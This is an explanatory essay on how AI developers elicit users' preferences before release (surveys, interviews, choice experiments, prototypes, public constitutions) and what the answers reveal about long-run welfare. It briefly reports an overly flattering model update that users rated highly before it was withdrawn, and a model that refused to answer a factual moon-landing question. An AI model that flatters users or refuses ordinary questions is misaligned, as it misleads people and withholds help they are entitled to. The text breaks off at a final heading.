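# Asking future users what they want from AI before release, and what their answers say about their long-run welfare

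## What developers can ask before release, and what counts as welfare

Before releasing an AI system, a company can ask future users what they want from it. Researchers call this elicitation, and it can take the form of a survey, an interview or a set of choices between sample answers. The responses help developers decide how a model should behave. It is harder to know how much developers can learn from them about users' long-run welfare, meaning how well people's lives go over months or years rather than how a single session feels.

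A developer about to release a general-purpose assistant, the sort people use for emails, code and medical questions, has to choose how warm and personal it will be by default. A cool assistant only answers the question, while a warm one adds jokes, expressions of feeling and remarks about itself, and asks how last week's job interview went. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) calls the warm kind relationship-seeking, because it behaves as if it were building a personal bond with the user. The choice matters even for products not marketed as companions, because a third of the 2,028 British adults surveyed for the paper had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

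OpenAI faced this decision when it gave ChatGPT a more conversational tone in November 2025. Axios reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) that users had formed strong attachments to the chatbot's personality and had openly rebelled against earlier changes. Writing for the company in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Simo explained that it offered a range of preset personalities because one default could not meet everyone's needs. A month later, OpenAI added a control for warmth with the options "more", "less" and "default", as Engadget described in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). Settings like these leave less for the company to decide, but it still has to choose the default.

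### From training to release

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned to continue text but has no consistent style. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how one developer trains it from there. OpenAI first fine-tunes the base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. This stage uses preference data, meaning people's ratings of answers or choices between them. One signal is whether users like an answer. Others cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and fit with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal also affects the result, so a developer who counts users' approval more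 heavily can make a model warmer without intending to.

The company then tests the finished candidate on fixed datasets, evaluates its safety and has in-house experts try it. Finally, it runs an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of real users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

Developers could consult prospective users at several of these points. They can ask for views while drafting the written specification, which OpenAI says it revises partly in response to public feedback. They can recruit prospective users to supply the preference data. They can also let volunteers try a candidate before launch. OpenAI proposed such an "alpha" phase in May 2025, after releasing an overly flattering update that users in its A/B tests had liked and withdrawing it within days. Early on, people can react only to descriptions and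 sample answers, but changes cost the developer little. By the alpha phase, they have used the assistant, but the developer has already paid to train it.

### Four questions

People can interpret the question "Would you like a warmer assistant?" in at least four ways, and the same person can answer each version differently without being inconsistent. Suppose a man lives alone and expects to use the assistant mostly for work.

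| Question | His answer | What bears on whether he is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do you want? | A warm one. It sounds nicer to talk to. | Mostly his own word, and his choices between samples |
| What do you predict you will do? | Use it for work and ignore the chat. | Records of his use |
| What do you think would be good for you? | A cooler one. He already spends his evenings on his phone. | How he fares over the following months |
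| What rule should apply to everyone? | Cool by default, with warmth as a setting, since teenagers will use it too. | Effects on other people, and arguments about fairness |

Two surveys could both record this man's answers correctly, yet one could count him as a vote for warmth and the other as a vote against. How much authority he has also depends on the question. He knows better than anyone what he wants. His forecast of his own behaviour is a prediction, which usage records can refute. When he judges what would be good for him, he knows a lot about himself but almost nothing about living with this product. When he proposes a rule for everyone, he is speaking as a citizen, with no special knowledge of how the rule would affect a fifteen-year-old.

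Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that current training methods make this kind of mistake when they treat people's judgments about a particular norm as overall preferences. Developers can ask about the two separately. In CoVal, a dataset that OpenAI published on Hugging Face, 1,012 people ranked sets of four answers to contested questions, first by personal preference and then by what would be best for the world. Fourteen of them ranked answers to a question about whether people should stop eating beef. Eight gave the same order both times, and six changed it, usually slightly. One participant ranked an answer defending beef as cultural heritage first by personal preference and last for the world.

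Responses from fourteen people to one prompt show only that the distinction means something to some respondents. The fixed order of the tasks may also have made the second ranking more like the first. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants also scored criteria for a good answer from −10 to +10. This step suits the warm assistant well because it shows trade-offs, such as empathy against directness, that a ranking alone does not. Neither exercise asked people to predict their own behaviour or to judge what would be good for them.

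### Stated, revealed and informed preference

A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, whether or not they have tried the thing. A revealed preference is what their actual choices suggest they want. The two often diverge. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) gives the usual explanation from economics, linking stated preferences to ideals, intentions and socially desirable responses, and revealed preferences to behaviour under real constraints. People can also have trouble putting what they want into words. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), as few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as the instructions they had written for an AI.

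Reading preferences off choices requires a model of how people choose. The most common one in machine learning, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the utility they can expect from it, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. Given enough choices, a developer can infer the utilities. But the formula treats mistakes as noise, whereas many human mistakes run in a consistent direction. If a warm assistant keeps the man talking for an hour when he had meant to spend ten minutes, the other fifty count in the model as evidence of how much he values the chat. The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1973 that choice is not the same as preference. Albert Hirschman added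 in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, so someone can choose the chat every evening and wish he did not want to. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* cites both.

Preference data is hard to classify as either stated or revealed preferences. A rater who picks the warmer of two answers has made a choice but does not have to live with the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class such comparisons as stated preferences.

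An informed preference is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts about the options. Nobody can observe it directly, but a developer can approximate it by giving people a trial, better information or more time to think. Economists have also tried correcting people's existing preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists several such methods, including "laundering" preferences to remove biases and excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. It objects that each method depends on a value judgment from outside the theory of preference. The objection seems right for the warm assistant, because a developer must already have a view about what is good for a lonely user to discount that user's long evenings as something like addiction.

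### Three accounts of welfare

Philosophers usually sort such views into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out along with the standard objections.

According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. This account is the most favourable to surveys, since a sincere answer reports part of what welfare consists of. But the simplest version, which counts only current desires, has few defenders, because people want disastrous things in moments of anger. Versions that count desires over a whole life are challenged by Derek Parfit's example of a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, with an endless free supply. Taking it would satisfy a great many desires, but it is hard to see any reason to start. One reply gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life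 as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. Developers following this reply would have to ask respondents how large a part they want an assistant to play in their lives, not just whether they like its tone.

In the orphan monk example, a man who has lived in a monastery since early childhood turns down work outside as a cook or a gardener, having no conception of either life. People answering questions about an assistant they have never used are in a similar but less extreme position. Because of cases like this, desire theorists tend towards counting informed desires, but on the encyclopedia's account, satisfying a desire benefits a person only if they actually have it. So a developer who makes the assistant cool because users would prefer that if they knew more, although they do not prefer it now, is not satisfying anyone's desires. The developer is instead assuming that some things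 are good for people whether or not they want them.

Hedonism identifies welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain. An answer given in advance is then a forecast of one's own feelings, which psychologists call affective forecasting, and should be trusted only as far as such forecasts are accurate. A rating after a session is closer to the feelings themselves, but it covers only minutes, while a hedonist has to consider months, including what the user would have enjoyed had he closed the app. The classic objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked while disconnecting them from the real world. Many people would refuse to plug in. Someone who refuses may also doubt that feeling cared for by an assistant is worth as much as a friend's care.

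Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as health, friendship, knowledge or competence, are good for a person apart from the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. On these theories, users' survey answers are evidence of what is good for them, but users can be wrong. If a warm assistant leaves a user with less time for friends, that counts against the assistant, however much the user likes it. Critics find this elitist. Some theorists respond with a hybrid theory, which says that friendship benefits a person only if they also want or enjoy it. Another response is to put autonomy on the list, which gives people's own decisions some weight even when they choose badly.

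None of the three settles what the developer should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can hold a demanding view of what makes a life go well and still reject any paternalistic interference.

### What the scales measure

Studies of chatbots mostly measure welfare with short questionnaires. Researchers call a questionnaire validated when its items give consistent results and its scores track related measures. Kirk and colleagues used four validated questionnaires. The WHO-5 measures general well-being by asking how often in the past two weeks the respondent has felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life. The PHQ-GAD-4 measures depression and anxiety by asking about low mood, loss of interest, nervousness and worry over the same period. An eight-item version of the UCLA loneliness scale asks about feelings, such as lacking companionship or being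 left out, while the Lubben-6 measures social connectedness by asking how many relatives and friends a person is in touch with, can confide in and can call on for help.

These instruments fit some of the three accounts of welfare better than others. The mood scales come closest to measuring welfare as hedonism defines it, although people's memory of the past two weeks is only a rough guide to how they felt at the time. The Lubben-6 measures social connection, which is one item on most objective lists. None of the four measures whether people are getting what they want out of life, whether they have become more or less competent, or whether they depend on the assistant.

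Loneliness needs particular care because a warm assistant may change people's answers without changing their circumstances. Someone who talks to it every night might truthfully stop reporting a lack of companionship while seeing fewer people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews research showing that companions can relieve loneliness in the moment, but that heavy, dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse. The study treats loneliness and the need to feel connected and cared for as separate outcomes. Kirk and colleagues instead combined loneliness and connectedness into one "social health" score because the two were correlated among their participants before the trial. This is statistically sound, but a combined score could miss a case where someone feels less lonely while their circle of friends shrinks.

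### Before use and after a session

The same person may well give one answer in a pre-release survey and another after a first conversation with the AI, partly because they are judging different things. In the survey, they judge a description ("friendly", "remembers what you tell it") and imagine the rest, perhaps drawing on films or an irritating customer-service bot. After the conversation, they judge what the AI actually said, including whether its jokes were good. They may also have had no fixed preference when they took the survey. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. Ten minutes with an assistant gives people reasons that they couldn't get from a questionnaire.

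A rating given after a session is better informed, but it also reflects novelty and passing mood. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated relationship-seeking models as more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points out of 100 in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. Use may also change what a person wants, so a later rating may partly reflect a taste that the product helped to form. To learn how people fare over months, a developer has to go back to the same people months later and compare them with a group who used a less warm assistant or none.

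## Surveys and interviews about what people want from AI

Developers and researchers mostly ask people what they want from AI in one of four ways: attitude surveys, open interviews, choice experiments and sessions with a mock-up. Surveys can reach people who have never used a chatbot, but they give respondents only a few words to react to. A mock-up gives people much more to react to, but researchers usually show it to small groups.

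### Attitude surveys

In an attitude survey, researchers put the same fixed questions to a sample meant to resemble a whole population. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran one called the Public Record in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel. It treated each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico as a separate sample, with quotas for age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. Weighting then increased the influence of under-represented groups so that the totals matched census figures.

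Anthropic gives a national margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of about 0.43 points, so the answers are roughly as precise as those of 27,000 people drawn at random. But the margin accounts only for random sampling error. People who join an online survey panel may also be more comfortable with technology than their neighbours, and weighting by age or education will not fully correct for that. Researchers can reduce this problem with a probability sample, in which they draw names or addresses at random from a list of the whole population and then follow up with the people selected. This costs more, and many of those people still refuse.

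Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases came first, with 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities, with 36%. Therapy and reducing loneliness were among the lowest-ranked. A top-three question measures priority, so a low ranking doesn't show that the public opposes a warm assistant. Someone who would enjoy a chatty assistant but cares more about curing cancer gives the same answer as someone who finds the idea repellent. Low priority is also compatible with wide use, which Kirk and colleagues found among British adults.

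Anthropic asked about fears differently from hopes, and warns that the two sets of percentages cannot be compared. Respondents flagged any of 20 harms that concerned them and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone above the lowest point as worried. By this broad definition, 64% worried about job loss and 56% about "cognitive dependency", meaning that people become unable to think for themselves.

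It also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Roughly a fifth of those worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with roughly a third of those who were not worried. On these figures, more than half of the people who expected significant disruption were not worried about dependency.

Anthropic concludes that dependency is so far mostly a fear about the future, but there are other possible explanations. People who fear dependence may avoid AI and so rely on it little. Among those who never use it at work, 62% were worried, compared with 46% of those who use it there daily. Others may have been worried about someone else, since educators were among the most worried occupations. The two questions also measure different things. A bookkeeper who uses AI for invoices could have a terrible week without it and still think for herself.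 Whatever the explanation, a developer could not find the people most reliant on AI by asking who worries about dependence.

Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly. If the wording stays the same, later waves will show whether worry changes as more people use AI every day. YouGov would have to survey the same people again to find out whether individuals have changed their minds.

### Opinions about other people's use

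In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress. For loneliness, 39% said hurt, 19% said help, 14% said neither and 27% were not sure. Opinion was more evenly split on stress, with 29% saying hurt and 22% saying help.

These answers don't establish what respondents want for themselves. Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support, yet 49% of them said chatbots hurt lonely users more than they help, and 23% said the reverse. Some of the 49% may regret their own use. Others may believe that it works for them but not for most people, or may never have used a chatbot this way. Pew's percentages are consistent with any mixture of the three.

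Respondents were also judging cause and effect, which they had little means of observing. Pew let them answer "not sure", and 40% of those aged 65 and over did so when asked about loneliness. Without that option, many of them would presumably have picked a side, and public opinion would have looked firmer than it was.

Unfamiliarity was an even bigger problem when ChatGPT was new. In *AI Hesitancy and Acceptability*, a survey about chatbots for chronic illness and long COVID, 40.5% of respondents were "not familiar at all" with AI chatbots, and 58.5% were unsure whether chatbots could give accurate medical advice. Even so, 40.2% said they would like a chatbot to understand their stress levels and emotional states. Many of them must have been reacting to the phrase, since they had no product in mind.

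One remedy is the vignette, a short description of a specific system that gives every respondent the same thing to picture. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) wrote ten for *Why (Not) Use AI?* and showed five to each of 197 people. They asked whether each system should be developed and, separately, whether the respondent would use it. On average, 84% supported developing the personal health tools and about 75% would use them. For AI systems that would take over a human job, both averages were 59%, but the two figures differed for individual jobs. Only 38% wanted an AI elementary school teacher developed, while 43% would use one. For one of the other jobs, 63% supported development and only 46% would use the system. A developer who asked only one of these questions would often misjudge the answer to the other.

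Researchers can also ask people only about their own lives. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, described 45 tasks that an AI agent might take over, across nine areas of life such as travel, money and mental health. Each of 289 American adults judged one task per area, so differences between areas could not come from different people answering. Respondents were keener to hand over communication and travel tasks than mental health tasks. Those who expected automation to make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. In their open comments, people often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept the final say. A question that asked only whether to automate a task would have missed this. All the respondents had used AI before, so the study cannot show what newcomers would want.

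### Interviews run by an AI

Open interviews let people bring up things that nobody thought to list, but they are slow because someone has to conduct and read each one. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude conducted the interviews and read them.

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by an AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked a set list of questions and made up follow-ups based on the replies. It asked what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued. Claude then sorted each conversation into categories, recording one main wish per person but every worry they raised.

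The largest group, 19% of interviewees, wanted to do better work. Another 14% wanted "personal transformation", a category that covers growth, therapy and companionship. About 3% of all interviewees wanted help with their mental health (21% of that category), and under 1% wanted a romantic connection with an AI (5% of the category). These figures count only one main wish per person, which makes demand for emotional support look small. Anthropic found that 16% of interviewees discussed emotional support as a benefit at some point in the interview.

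Follow-up questions drew out answers that a fixed question would have missed. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what it would make possible, they said they wanted time with their families. Perhaps they had wanted this all along, but asking people for their deeper reasons also encourages them to give loftier answers, since few will offer a mundane reason.

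Interviews can also show mixed feelings within one person. Interviewees who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. In the Public Record, by contrast, people worried about dependence were less likely to expect disruption. But the Public Record asked the general public about losing the ability to think, while the interviewees were Claude users talking about emotional reliance, and many had some experience of it. Fear of losing the ability to think may therefore be most common among people who stay away from AI, and fear of emotional reliance among those most involved with it.

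The order of the questions may have strengthened the link. Anthropic acknowledges that asking people for a hope, and then for something that would go against it, encourages them to describe tensions. It replies that this effect should be about equal for every tension, whereas the overlap between a benefit and its matching harm ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the baseline across the five it measured. This variation is a good reason to think that emotional support divides people's feelings more than, say, the economic effects of AI do, but the order of the questions could still have inflated all five overlaps.

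The interviewees were existing users, which is a bigger limitation for anyone planning a release. They had found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted. People who had tried it and given up were less likely to respond, and those put off by chatbots altogether had no account. Future users will include some people from both groups. The interviewees also described their hopes and fears to the company's own product, which may have made some of them more polite.

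Recruiting from fan communities can narrow a sample further. *Digital Companionship* (2025) recruited users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion app, through social media groups for each chatbot and through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It checked for bots, repeat entries and nonsensical answers. These checks can show that a real person filled in the form only once, but people who join a Replika group probably differ from people who deleted the app after a week.

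### Asking what happens if nobody builds it

People who judge a product on its own may forget to compare it with what they would do without it. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) built this comparison into a survey of 295 Americans, recruited on Prolific from five ethnic groups and two age bands.

Participants read about "Tech-X", a system much like the chatbots of the time, and "Tech-X 10", a far more capable version five to ten years in the future. They listed uses for each and picked the one they thought AI would change most. For that use, they described and rated the benefits, the harms from misuse and the harms if the system worked badly. They then described the harms and benefits if companies never built it or the government banned it. Finally, they said whether it should be developed, and 83% said yes.

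Answers to the questions about not building were the strongest predictors of people's decisions. In a statistical model with all the ratings on a common scale, higher ratings for the harms of not building predicted more approval, with a coefficient of 0.27, and higher ratings for the benefits of not building predicted less, at −0.20. The benefits of building had a coefficient of 0.16. The two kinds of harm from building had smaller effects that could have been due to chance, so a developer who asked only about those harms would have learned little about what people decided.

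The order of the survey may explain part of this. The questions about not building came just before the final verdict, so those answers were fresh in people's minds, and the paper notes that ordering could have affected responses. Swapping the two blocks for half the participants would test this. The 83% also comes from people judging a use they had thought of themselves, so it shouldn't be read as a public vote on a company's product.

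Asking people to compare building a technology with not building it brings out effects on welfare that a question about features would miss. One participant said that without the technology, lonely people would lose a chance to do something about their loneliness. Another, who wanted help planning meals, thought that having to ask other people instead might bring them closer together. The case for making a warm assistant depends heavily on what a person would do in the evening without one, and both participants were making claims about that.

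### Choice experiments

People who rate features one at a time can ask for all of them. A choice experiment, also called a conjoint or discrete choice study, makes them give something up. Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, sets out the usual procedure. Researchers choose a few attributes, such as tone or price, and give each a few possible levels. His survey software allows up to six attributes with four levels each, because respondents tire quickly beyond that. Since this already makes 4,096 possible products, the software selects a small set in which each attribute varies almost independently of the others. Respondents then make a series of choices between two or more products. An invented example for the warm assistant might look like this:

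| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tone | Warm | Neutral |
| Remembers earlier chats | No | Yes |
| Price per month | £10 | £5 |

The analysis gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up to get a score V for each assistant. The chance that someone picks A is then

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

This is the Boltzmann formula applied to two options. If 65% of people choose the warm assistant when two assistants differ only in tone, the weight for warmth is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. In practice several features change at once, so the software finds the set of weights that makes all the recorded choices most probable. Suppose these are 0.62 for warmth, 0.90 for memory and −0.10 for each pound of the price. Assistant A, which is warm and costs £10, scores 0.62 − 1.00 = −0.38. Assistant B, which has memory and costs £5, scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, so about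 31% of people should choose A.

Dividing one weight by another shows how much of one feature people would trade for another. Here, warmth is worth 0.62/0.10, or £6.20 a month. *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* describes including a price for this purpose. Participants in such a study don't pay anything, so the figure may differ from what they would really pay. Ratios are still safer than raw weights for comparing groups, because people who answer carelessly choose closer to 50:50, which shrinks all their weights together.

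An average weight can also hide disagreement. If 65% of choices favour warmth, everyone may lean slightly that way, or 65% of people may always want it and the rest never. Warmth is a reasonable default in the first case, but in the second a setting to change it matters more, because the default will annoy about a third of users. Models that let the weights vary between people can distinguish the two cases, as long as each person makes enough choices.

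Two papers from the University of Augsburg use this method for mental health support. The researchers started with 24 features of good communication and narrowed them to six for the choice experiment by asking 414 Americans to pick the most and least important from small subsets (best–worst scaling). *Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots* (Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2026) found strong demand for both reflective listening and the ability to assess several symptoms among the 268 people who considered an AI chatbot. This suggests that people who want to feel listened to may not accept less competence in return.

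*Trade-offs in mental health support* (Neuendorf, Angermayr and Scherr, 2026) found that what people wanted also depended on the provider. In the full sample of 1,011, people considering an in-person clinician put more weight on support after the consultation, while listening stood out for chatbots, online communities and clinicians seen online. Developers therefore cannot assume that people want the same things from a chatbot as from an in-person clinician.

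Respondents in a choice experiment can weigh only the features they are shown, and the researchers' own decisions shaped this list of six. To allow fair comparisons, they kept only features that could apply to every kind of provider, which excluded anything specific to chatbots, such as reminding people that it is a machine. The sample used to narrow the list was about a quarter each Christian, Muslim, Jewish and non-religious, so it was diverse but unlike the American population.

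Brauner notes that tables can lead people to look at one or two rows and ignore the rest, or to judge each row separately when in life they would react to the whole. His software can turn each combination of features into a short story or a picture, and he tried the pictures with 55 people choosing between care robots. Stories and pictures make the options easier to imagine, but a generated picture may include details that nobody meant to test. Reading a story about a warm assistant is also very different from talking to one.

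### Mock-ups and prototypes

In a mock-up session, people react to something close to the product. The researcher writes realistic situations, prepares different versions of the assistant's behaviour, collects ratings and asks people to explain them. Huang, Xu and Hong (2026), in *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, showed 51 people replies with no, moderate or deep emotion in twelve everyday scenarios. People often valued deep empathy but preferred moderation in some situations. A single question about whether they wanted an emotional chatbot would not have shown that their preferences varied by situation.

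Participants can also adjust the behaviour themselves. In *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (2024), office workers used sliders to set a chatbot's formality, personification, empathy, sociability and humour, and their preferences differed across seven applications. Sliders are useful to a developer choosing a default because they measure how much of a trait people want, not just whether they want it. But as with any mock-up, people are responding to a sample, and a joke they like there may become tiresome after many conversations.

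Some researchers have replaced participants with simulations. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) repeated an earlier study in which people looked at storyboards and imagined a home assistant's ideal personality, but used AI-generated characters with the original participants' average personality scores. The characters imagined assistants that were more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable than themselves. Simulations like this can reveal a confusing storyboard before researchers recruit anyone, but they are poor evidence of what people want from a new kind of product, because the language model has learned from people who had not used the product either.

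The wording of a question can change which replies people prefer, even when they can read the replies. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, to rank answers to requests for help with self-discipline. When an AI had polished both human and AI-written advice, they ranked the human-written advice higher as best overall but the AI-written advice higher for long-term benefit. A developer could therefore train a model to favour different advice depending on which question they asked. In a separate survey of 148 undergraduates, many said they would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend-like AI or an ordinary chatbot than with a coach-like one. Their preferences varied with their well-being and their trust in AI, so contented students might choose a different default from unhappy ones.

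A working prototype is the closest thing to the finished product that people can try before release. In two of the studies in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then chatted for five minutes with one or the other, which was not always the one they had chosen. Afterwards they stated their preference again. Talking to the AI had shifted preferences even among people who had not chosen it, so a developer who asked only before the chat would have recorded preferences that five minutes of use could change.

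## Public input that changed how a model behaves

After asking people what they want, a developer has to turn their answers into something a model can learn from. Written rules are useful for this because people can debate a rule such as "be friendly" and a developer can train a model to follow it. Researchers working with Anthropic have trained a model on principles that members of the public proposed and voted on. OpenAI instead compared people's preferences with rules it had already written, then revised some of those rules.

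### A constitution from about a thousand Americans

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model trained on principles gathered from the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran the project jointly. They adapted Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. Usually a small group of the developer's staff picks the principles.

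A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers more usable but excluded the people least familiar with chatbots.

Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements because people in the pilots had been confused without examples. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which cut down on repeats and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person.

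The researchers then removed duplicates, hateful remarks and statements too garbled to understand. They also removed requests that a constitution could not meet, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

To choose among them, the software placed participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they had voted and divided them into clusters of like-minded people. It found two. Each statement s then received a score for "group-aware consensus":

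GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Each term is the estimated probability that a random member of one group agrees with the statement, and each additional group adds another term to multiply. Unlike a simple majority vote, the score protects minorities. Suppose group A has 900 members and group B has 100, and 95% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a statement. About 90% of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.50, or 0.475.

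The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, matching the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work with a constitution of similar length. This put the cut-off score at 0.723, so a statement needed roughly 85% support in each group to be included. They then merged statements with the same meaning and reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

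Participants largely agreed. On the typical statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were about 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of common ground that could cross party lines, but acknowledge that people can agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. One of the public's principles asks for the response that is "most friendly". For the warm assistant, that could mean a polite tone or asking how last week's job interview went. The participants saw no sample answers, so we can't tell from their votes which they meant. The researchers also gave every principle equal weight and left the model to handle conflicts, such as when the friendliest answer is not the most objective.

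### How the public's model compared

In Constitutional AI, a model writes two answers to a prompt, and an AI judges which better fits a principle from the constitution. These judgments replace people's ratings in reinforcement learning. The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the standard one Anthropic had published for Claude. They kept everything else the same, including the random seeds, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

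About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to aim for than behaviour to avoid. The two models did equally well on language and maths tests. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability.

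Huang and colleagues also had paid raters chat with two models at once and pick the better reply, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. They found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models differed by 22 points on the other measure, but it is unclear which one did better, because the paper's text calls the measure harmlessness and its results table calls it harmfulness. The gap is small either way, since 22 points on the usual version of this scale means winning about 53% of comparisons.

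On political survey questions, the public's model matched Americans' opinions less closely than the standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers think this happened because it declined to give an opinion more often, which it probably did because participants had asked for impartiality. Participants had voted on how a chatbot should behave, which doesn't mean they wanted it to share their views. On factual questions, the same emphasis made the model more forthcoming. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

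The experiment shows that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it noticeably less capable. It does not show that the change was good for anyone, because nobody measured how users fared. The raters judged single replies, and the bias test used fixed questions. Huang and colleagues call for more realistic testing of how such models affect the people who use them. Anthropic later added a principle from this project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

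### OpenAI's survey and the Model Spec

OpenAI started with a set of rules, its Model Spec, and looked for places where the public disagreed with it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains how the company did this using the rankings described earlier, in which about a thousand people put four answers in order. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, the rest lived in 18 other countries, and all could read English. OpenAI showed them between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people reasonably disagree about what a model should do, and did not ask them to read the Model Spec. For each prompt, it generated three answers reflecting different opinions and added a fourth from GPT-4o.

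To compare the rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four answers using the Spec's rules. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

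The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec reflects people's preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the rules. Its rankings might therefore agree with people's even where the Spec gives little guidance. Having it rank the same answers without the Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from the rules.

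OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a model read the rankings and explanations, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for instance, the researcher inferred that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher could not read every response from a much larger group. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether either set of drafts reflected what they had meant.

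The proposals then went to internal review. Two outside summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe the main decisions in the same way.

| What participants favoured | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political content written for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified a rule that already allowed general political persuasion |
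| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It fitted OpenAI's earlier intentions, but needed more research and safeguards |

On this evidence, participants influenced the wording of the rules more than their substance. The change OpenAI adopted clarified an existing rule, and it held back the two proposals that would have allowed something new. Its reasons are worth considering. Someone ranking four answers to one prompt has no reason to think about what would happen if a political campaign sent a million tailored messages. OpenAI also says that participants judged erotica without weighing it against children's safety or emotional reliance on the model.

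OpenAI weighed the content people had said they wanted against its concern about emotional reliance, which is a question of long-run welfare. The company reported no measurements of how users fared with or without that content, so it was comparing a stated preference with its own forecast of harm.

### From a changed rule to a changed model

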